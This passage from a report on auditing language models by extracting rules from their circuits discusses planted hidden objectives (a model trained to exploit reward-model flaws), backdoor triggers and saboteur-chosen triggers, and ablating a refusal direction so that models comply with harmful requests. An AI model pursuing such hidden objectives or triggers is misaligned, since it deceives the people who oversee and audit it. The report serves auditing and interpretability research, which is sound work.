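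Without the questions about "and", 11% of workers failed the entry quiz for cities and 13% failed it for mushrooms. With those questions, the failure rates were 31% and 44%. The workers were paid and had good records on the platform. An analyst who writes rules for readers outside the field should probably write "only if both of these are true" instead of a bare AND.

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject, and smaller ones easier when they didn't. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display that gave every attribute a weight and sorted the attributes into evidence for and against. A similar display might help with conditions that are hard to simplify. For the weighted sum behind the shop's apology feature,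 a two-column list with "refund" on one side and "thank" on the other might be easier to use than the formula.

For an auditor, the preference for longer rules is mainly a warning that a convincing rule may be unfaithful. Suppose a rule says that the model apologises "if the message contains 'refund' and the customer sounds angry". People may find this more convincing than the same rule without the anger condition, because it resembles an explanation of why a person would apologise. If the model ignores anger, the extra condition makes the rule more persuasive but less faithful. Only an intervention on the model can reveal this error.

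Readers also tend to overlook how much evidence a rule has. In a third experiment, workers saw how many films each rule covered and the percentage it got right. They favoured rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no measurable difference. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). The first rule's true rate probably lies between 49% and 55%, while the second's could easily be anywhere from 40% to 65%. A careful auditor can calculate these ranges from the counts, but many readers will need them written out.

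The participants judged plausibility at a glance and could not test the rules, and most were not experts in the subjects. An auditor with access to the model is better able to judge the rules. Still, the experiments show that a reader's approval is poor evidence that a rule is true.

### Why rule extraction had little impact

In their 1999 paper *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik argued that rule extraction had not had the impact it should have after nearly a decade of active research, and blamed several issues that researchers commonly overlooked. Johansson and colleagues set out the argument in more detail, writing that most researchers evaluated comprehensibility, fidelity and accuracy but neglected scalability and generality.

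Craven and Shavlik's definition of scalability covers the length of the result as well as the running time. A method that finishes quickly on a large network but returns thousands of rules has not scaled in a way that helps readers. They recommended work on letting users control the trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity, as the length penalty in G-REX does. They also recommended work on "anytime" extraction, which a user can stop at any moment and still get the best rules found so far. TREPAN suits this well because it always expands the part of the tree with the most fidelity to gain.

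A method is general if it works without special training or a particular architecture. Craven and Shavlik thought that methods without this generality would never be widely accepted, and that ideally a method would also work on models that aren't neural networks. Much of the recent work on transformers falls short of this standard. Weight-sparse transformers and Transformer Programs both need special training, and the decompiler for D-RASP handles only one way of representing position. Methods that only query the model are more general, but they don't provide the evidence about internal steps that makes circuits attractive.

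A less damning explanation for the lack of impact is that few people may have needed extracted rules because few used neural networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found many papers from the 1990s and then a decline, which they think may reflect falling interest in the networks themselves. Neural networks are now widely used, so this explanation no longer applies, and the neglected criteria are now the more important part of the diagnosis.

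### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The most direct way to test whether a tool helps auditors is to plant a behaviour in a model and ask people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training.

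Three of the teams uncovered the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send messages to the model, and failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

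*AuditBench* (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and tested it on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model it was investigating. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests did not improve the agent's results, so a reader can fail to use the answer even when a tool's output contains it.

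In both studies, the interpretability tools supplied clues, such as active features and the texts that activate them, which an auditor had to turn into a hypothesis. No published experiment appears to have given auditors condition-action rules extracted from a transformer's circuits and measured whether they found more problems or found them faster. The case for using such rules in auditing therefore rests on the experiments with alien recipes and mushrooms, and on the general appeal of written rules.

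A suitable experiment would not be hard to design, because the Gaperon models already contain triggers whose conditions and effects their developers know. One group of auditors could get only the model, a second could also get feature descriptions, and a third could get extracted rules. A fourth group should get plausible but wrong rules, since these may do harm even if correct rules help. Lage and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which very detailed explanations increased doctors' trust but also made them rely on the software too much.

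In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes the right measure for such a test, which is whether an explanation lets an expert catch the model's errors, and how quickly. By that standard, an explanation that leads someone to trust a wrong answer has failed, even if the person is satisfied with it. The paper is a research agenda and does not report results.

### Programs and language models as readers

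Long lists of rules are less of a problem if a person does not have to read them. Friedman and colleagues needed around 100 rules for most attention features, so the 100 features they tested in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would need about 1.4 million rules. Reading them all at one second per rule would take 400 hours. A program can search the same list almost immediately for rules that contradict each other, can never apply, or permit something the shop forbids.

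The best list depends on whether a person or a program will use it. Lal and Mithal describe analysts using black-box methods to summarise a network and decompositional methods to get a fuller account. Of their two lists for the income data, a person would want the shortened one, but a program should get the exact one. If the program finds no rule in the exact list that leads to a forbidden result, the network never produces that result on any valid input. Searching the short list would prove nothing about the inputs on which the list and the network disagree.

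Auditors are often investigating one bad reply and need only the rule that produced it. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a whole rule set describes the model, while the single rule that fired explains the case. Software can pick out that rule, however long the list is. In a circuit, several rules usually contribute to the same sum, so the software would have to return the largest positive and negative contributions and report how much it left out.

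Barez envisages a language-model agent that takes an expert's objection to a model's output in plain English, finds the responsible features, chooses how to edit the model and checks for side effects. In one of his examples, the model diagnoses a lung infection in a patient who has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight. The agent reports that features for air travel were inactive and that the model gave too little weight to jet lag.

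The example shows why a person has to check the proposed correction as well as the explanation. Jet lag does not cause breathlessness, but a long flight can cause a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. The agent would be right that the model had ignored the flight but wrong about why the flight mattered. In Barez's design the edit is permanent, so a mistaken correction would affect every later patient with the same symptoms.

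If an agent reports a trigger, the auditor can test it with a single message. A report that no trigger exists is much harder to check, because it depends on whether the rules are complete, whether their feature names are accurate and whether the agent searched for the right thing. In that case, the auditor should ask for the exact query, run it with ordinary software and then examine the fidelity tests behind the rules. Someone also has to decide what the shop's model is forbidden to do, since that decision can't come from the rules or the agent.

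## Whether modern circuits resist compression into rules

Most of the circuits that researchers have turned into readable rules come from small or specially trained models, and some critics think this will never work for larger ones. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, compares large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing single molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the weights by more than a billion to one.

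The objection that modern circuits resist compression into rules can mean that no short set of rules describes the circuit, that a short set exists but is impractical to find, or that researchers can find one but it omits the cases an auditor cares about. These claims need different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

### Whether short rules exist

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

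This argument is strong against a one-paragraph account of a whole model but weaker against rules for one circuit, because those rules can leave out nearly everything else the model has learned. A large network can also contain a small program, as with the four-layer model whose translation shrank from 16 million lines to three.

Hinton's point applies mainly to the terms inside a rule. "If the pedestrian feature is active, brake" is short only because it leaves out how the feature recognises a pedestrian, which is the hard part. An auditor may find no short way to rewrite that condition in terms of pixels.

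Arithmetic is a useful test because a short program for it exists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models use one. They studied four models with up to 70 billion parameters, focusing on Llama3-8B and prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of that model's upper 16 layers were enough to produce correct answers.

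Many of these neurons work as condition-action rules. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two identical operands. No neuron has to compute the answer, because the right number collects support from many rules at once. With invented strengths, the sum might look like this:

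| Rule that fires on 226 − 68 | 148 | 158 | 159 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Result ends in 8 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Result is between 140 and 165 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Result leaves 2 when divided by 4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognisable type of rule. This is encouraging for extraction, but the result is far from compressed, with thousands of rules for a task that a programmer would code in one line.

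That one line would even have perfect fidelity on their prompts, since they kept only problems the model answers correctly. But it describes arithmetic rather than the model, so it could never predict the model's mistakes.

The neurons' rules do not predict mistakes well either. A neuron counted as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most had an overlap above 0.6 with the prompts the rule covers, which leaves room for many exceptions. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A list of conditions without strengths would not show this difference.

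The number of rules may also depend on the units they describe. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found similar heuristics in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a smaller 18-layer model, using transcoder features instead of neurons. In the smaller model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition. With numbers from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 such problems, so one rule per feature would give a list almost a third as long as a table of every answer.

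Some of these features act as a lookup table, with entries such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, found that models represent numbers as a helix. On a circle divided into ten parts, 6 lies at six tenths of a turn and 9 at nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5. The single rule "add the angles" replaces the table entries for all 100 pairs of final digits.

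Researchers from several laboratories warn, in a review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure such as the helix. A long rule list might therefore be a product of the transcoder. But Ameisen and colleagues also found important features that the helix's angles do not describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

Rules found with one input format can also apply to others. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format, and the rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The shared neurons mostly followed the same types of rule in all three formats, so an analyst would not need a separate list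 for each.

They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, both runs used the same numbers, and the copied activity came from layers where the answer was already readable. The copying may have just transferred the answer to the failed run, so the overlap between the lists is better evidence of shared rules.

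### The search for a refusal circuit

Most auditors care more about how a model comes to refuse a harmful request than about how it subtracts. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, an undated project for a research programme application, Tan searched for the refusal circuit in a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found a single direction in language models' activations that controls refusal. When they removed it, the models complied with harmful requests. Tan wanted to know which components write that direction and which read it.

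The prompts came in pairs that differed by one word, such as requests for instructions to assemble a bomb or a table. Swapping the activations of a single attention or MLP layer between the two prompts in a pair mostly had no effect. Tan attributes this partly to many components computing refusal together and partly to self-repair, in which other components compensate for the changed one.

Groups of components had clearer effects. Eight attention heads in the middle layers attended from the end of the prompt to the word that made the prompt harmful or harmless. Replacing their activity on harmful prompts with activity from harmless ones removed 90% of the difference in Tan's refusal score, and the model stopped refusing. The reverse swap restored 70% of it. The model then declined to explain how to assemble a table because "that could be dangerous", but it still helped with the other two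 harmless requests.

This looks like the start of a detector, but the heads did not seem to matter on more varied prompts. Tan calls the project "a largely negative result" and doubts that a clearly defined refusal circuit exists.

The project is weak evidence that no rules exist, because it was a small study of one model and its units were whole heads and layers, which may divide the computation badly. Ameisen and colleagues report that features for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. The condition for refusing may therefore be a long list of alternatives joined by "or", which would not be crisp, though a program could still check it.

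Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can measure and alter without tracing a circuit. The refusal direction supports this approach, since someone who wants to switch refusal off needs only the direction. But it gives an auditor only the action part of a rule, not the condition, because the auditor can't tell from the direction alone which requests will activate it.

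### The cost of finding the rules

Even for networks that have short rules, no known method can find them quickly every time. To see why, take a logical formula such as

$$(a \lor \lnot b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor d)$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Anyone can turn such a formula into a network with one hidden unit for each bracket and an output unit that switches on only if every bracket is true. If no combination of values satisfies the formula, the output never switches on and the correct rule list is empty. A method that always found the shortest exact list would therefore also determine whether any formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for every formula.

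Mostefa Golea published a hardness result for rule extraction in 1996. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the corresponding problem for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites their paper for the claim that mechanistic analysis of larger models is computationally prohibitive.

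A worst-case result shows that there are networks on which every fast method fails, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them, so it cannot by itself support that claim about any particular model. Early methods scaled badly when many inputs mattered, but MofN still reduced a trained network with about 3,000 links to nine rules.

Analysts can also settle for less than the shortest exact description. Hadad and colleagues, who cite the work on circuits, guarantee that their circuits contain nothing superfluous in certain senses, but not that they are the smallest possible.

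Approximate rules are another way around the problem, but they are risky for auditors because rules with near-perfect fidelity can still miss a hidden trigger. A saboteur can choose a trigger that is hard to find, so worst-case results matter more for sabotage than for behaviors a model learns in ordinary training.

Backup components make circuits harder to reduce to rules, even when nobody is hiding anything. If either of two attention heads can produce an apology, a search that tests removing each component separately and discards those whose removal does no harm will discard both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such arrangements as OR gates, and its experiments indicate that these gates typically link several backup paths.

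Removing heads in pairs would reveal the arrangement, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Adding one head's signal at a time takes 144 tests but would miss heads that work only in combination.

In the bag of heuristics, nearly every rule has partial backups. If any one row of the subtraction table is removed, 158 still has the highest total. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type should cover fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Removing neurons of several types, chosen to fit each problem, reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

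Finding circuits also takes a lot of researchers' time. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers had found a group of components involved in one task, but these components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. Training a weight-sparse model makes circuits easier to read but takes far more computing power.

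*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* suggests studying a small model in place of a large one, provided both solve the task in the same way. To test whether they do, Sun and Toneva create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method unchanged. They check whether the two models' internal representations are about as similar to each other as each model's are to those of its own variants. A score near 1 means the test cannot distinguish the two models.

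The models completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 on average, while comparisons within each family scored 0.73 and 0.92, respectively. Earlier research had also found one consistent method in Pythia models of very different sizes and another in GPT-2. The larger models' circuits had more components but used the same method, so a bigger circuit doesn't always need a longer rule.

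The saving is smaller than it sounds because Sun and Toneva started from circuits other researchers had already found in these models. Two models could also share a main rule but differ in their exceptions, and 200 sentences of one kind would probably not reveal the difference.

### What the rules leave out

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that compression loses the "long tail" of unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. For auditing, this is the most serious part of their case. The rules that MofN extracted had this weakness, since they reproduced few of their networks' errors.

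Attribution graphs give some idea of how much current methods leave out. Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP layers with transcoder features and trace one output token back through the active features to the prompt. Whatever the features fail to reproduce enters the graph as error nodes, which affect later nodes but have no explanation of their own. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features rather than errors. Removing minor features makes the graph easier to read but lowers the score, as in this example of a model completing an acronym:

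| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes. Even the largest graph here leaves 13% unexplained, and it describes a single prompt.

A harder test runs the features alone, without error nodes to correct them. For the 18-layer model, the features' top prediction for the next token matched the model's own on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

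The features also explain much more on some prompts than on others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. They estimate that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say their published examples are successes.

One failure that would worry an auditor involved a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They consider this unsurprising because the transcoder had seen little text of that kind. This is only one prompt, but it fits the concern that explanations fail most often on unusual inputs.

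Some gaps come from the design of the graphs. They take the attention pattern as given, so when Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer to the letter "B" but not to the date 1945. They also show only active features by default, so they can omit a rule's exceptions, which often involve one feature suppressing another. In one circuit, features for familiar names suppress a "can't answer" feature, which analysts won't see unless they know to look for it.

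An attribution graph describes how a model handled one input, so it is not yet a rule. The multi-laboratory review compares it to an execution trace, which records a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but an analyst has to compare many graphs to find out how the model adds any two numbers.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured how much of a model's computation is needed for its predictions, without trying to interpret that computation. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of several thousand short texts, they searched for a small subgraph of the computation that reproduced the model's prediction. Each subgraph consists of edges, and each edge carries one component's contribution to a token's vector. The search added edges in order of size, so a better search might find smaller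 subgraphs.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. Recovering 40% to 60% of the total probability took about 1% of the edges, and recovering much more took roughly ten times as many. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges on a 100-token text, so even the top prediction alone takes some 5,000 edges, and about half of the probability takes some 50,000.

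The smallest subgraphs mainly captured simple statistics, such as how common each word is. Rare words and uncertain predictions needed more of the model. If the shop's model approves a forbidden refund with a probability of 1% on ordinary messages, a subgraph chosen to recover the top prediction could easily leave this behavior out. If a rare trigger causes the approval instead, the approval may be the top prediction on the message that contains the trigger. The subgraph for that message could be small, but the analyst would have to find the message first.

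More than one explanation may match a network completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exactly one of *x* and *y* is true". Many of its subnetworks computed this function perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Two different programs also passed a stricter test than matching the output, in which intermediate values are swapped.

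The function has at least two natural programs. One checks that *x* or *y* is true and that they are not both true. The other checks for *x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*:

| *x* | *y* | *x* or *y* | *x* and *y* | *x* without *y* | *y* without *x* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

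The two programs' intermediate columns differ, but their outputs are the same on every possible input. An auditor who only wants to predict the network's output can use either program. Méloux and colleagues discuss such a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation must support prediction or control but need not be unique.

Language models are harder because nobody can test every input. Two rule sets may both match the shop's model on 10,000 messages and still give different answers for a message unlike any of those tested. The best remedy is to look for messages where the rule sets differ and run the model on them.

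Real models may use more than one method for the same task. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which high-level explanation best fits a model's comparisons, and notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model. If they do, a published set of rules that covers only the heuristics might be wrong on the inputs where the model uses exact computation.

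### How much of the model an audit has to cover

The published successes each involve a narrow range of inputs, such as Python strings, lists without repeats or a known trigger phrase. Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. Nikankin and colleagues found rule-like neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters, while some models with at most four layers could not be decompiled. However, the larger model handled only four-token prompts, and its neurons gave a long list of rough rules rather than a short, exact program.

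Few audits need an explanation of everything a model does. The amount that an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question about the shop's model | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does "refund" make an apology more likely? | One rule and an intervention that tests it |
| What makes the model apologise to customers? | Every important rule that affects "Sorry" on customer messages |
| Can the model ever approve a refund above the limit? | Every route to approval, and a bound on whatever the rules leave out |

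Current methods could answer the first question, even if rules for other parts of the model are missing. The last question concerns a single action, but almost any part of the model might contribute to it, so the auditor may need to cover much of the model. However, the auditor only has to limit the effect of the other parts, without explaining them.

Suppose the model approves a refund when the logit for approval exceeds the logit for refusal. On requests above the limit, the known rules contribute a total of at least 3.0 in favour of refusal. In 10,000 tests, the unexplained remainder never contributes more than 1.4 in favour of approval, so the model refuses every time. The rules are incomplete, but the missing part is too small to change the decision in these tests.

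A scrambled message might push the unexplained contribution up to 3.5, which would be enough for approval. The tests don't rule this out, and a proof that covers every message is far beyond current methods. But if the shop runs the features alongside the model, it can measure the unexplained contribution on each new message and send any request where it exceeds, say, 2.0 to an employee. The rule would then have a stated limit:

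```
IF      the refund is above the limit
THEN    the model refuses
UNLESS  unexplained components contribute more than 3.0 towards approval
CHECK   send the request to a person if they contribute more than 2.0
```

Such a check would use extra computing power on every message, and it would work only if the known rules kept contributing at least 3.0, which the shop would also have to measure.

A simpler tool may be better when the auditor only wants to detect something. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A shop that wants to flag angry customers should use the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes, even if no one can read its rules.
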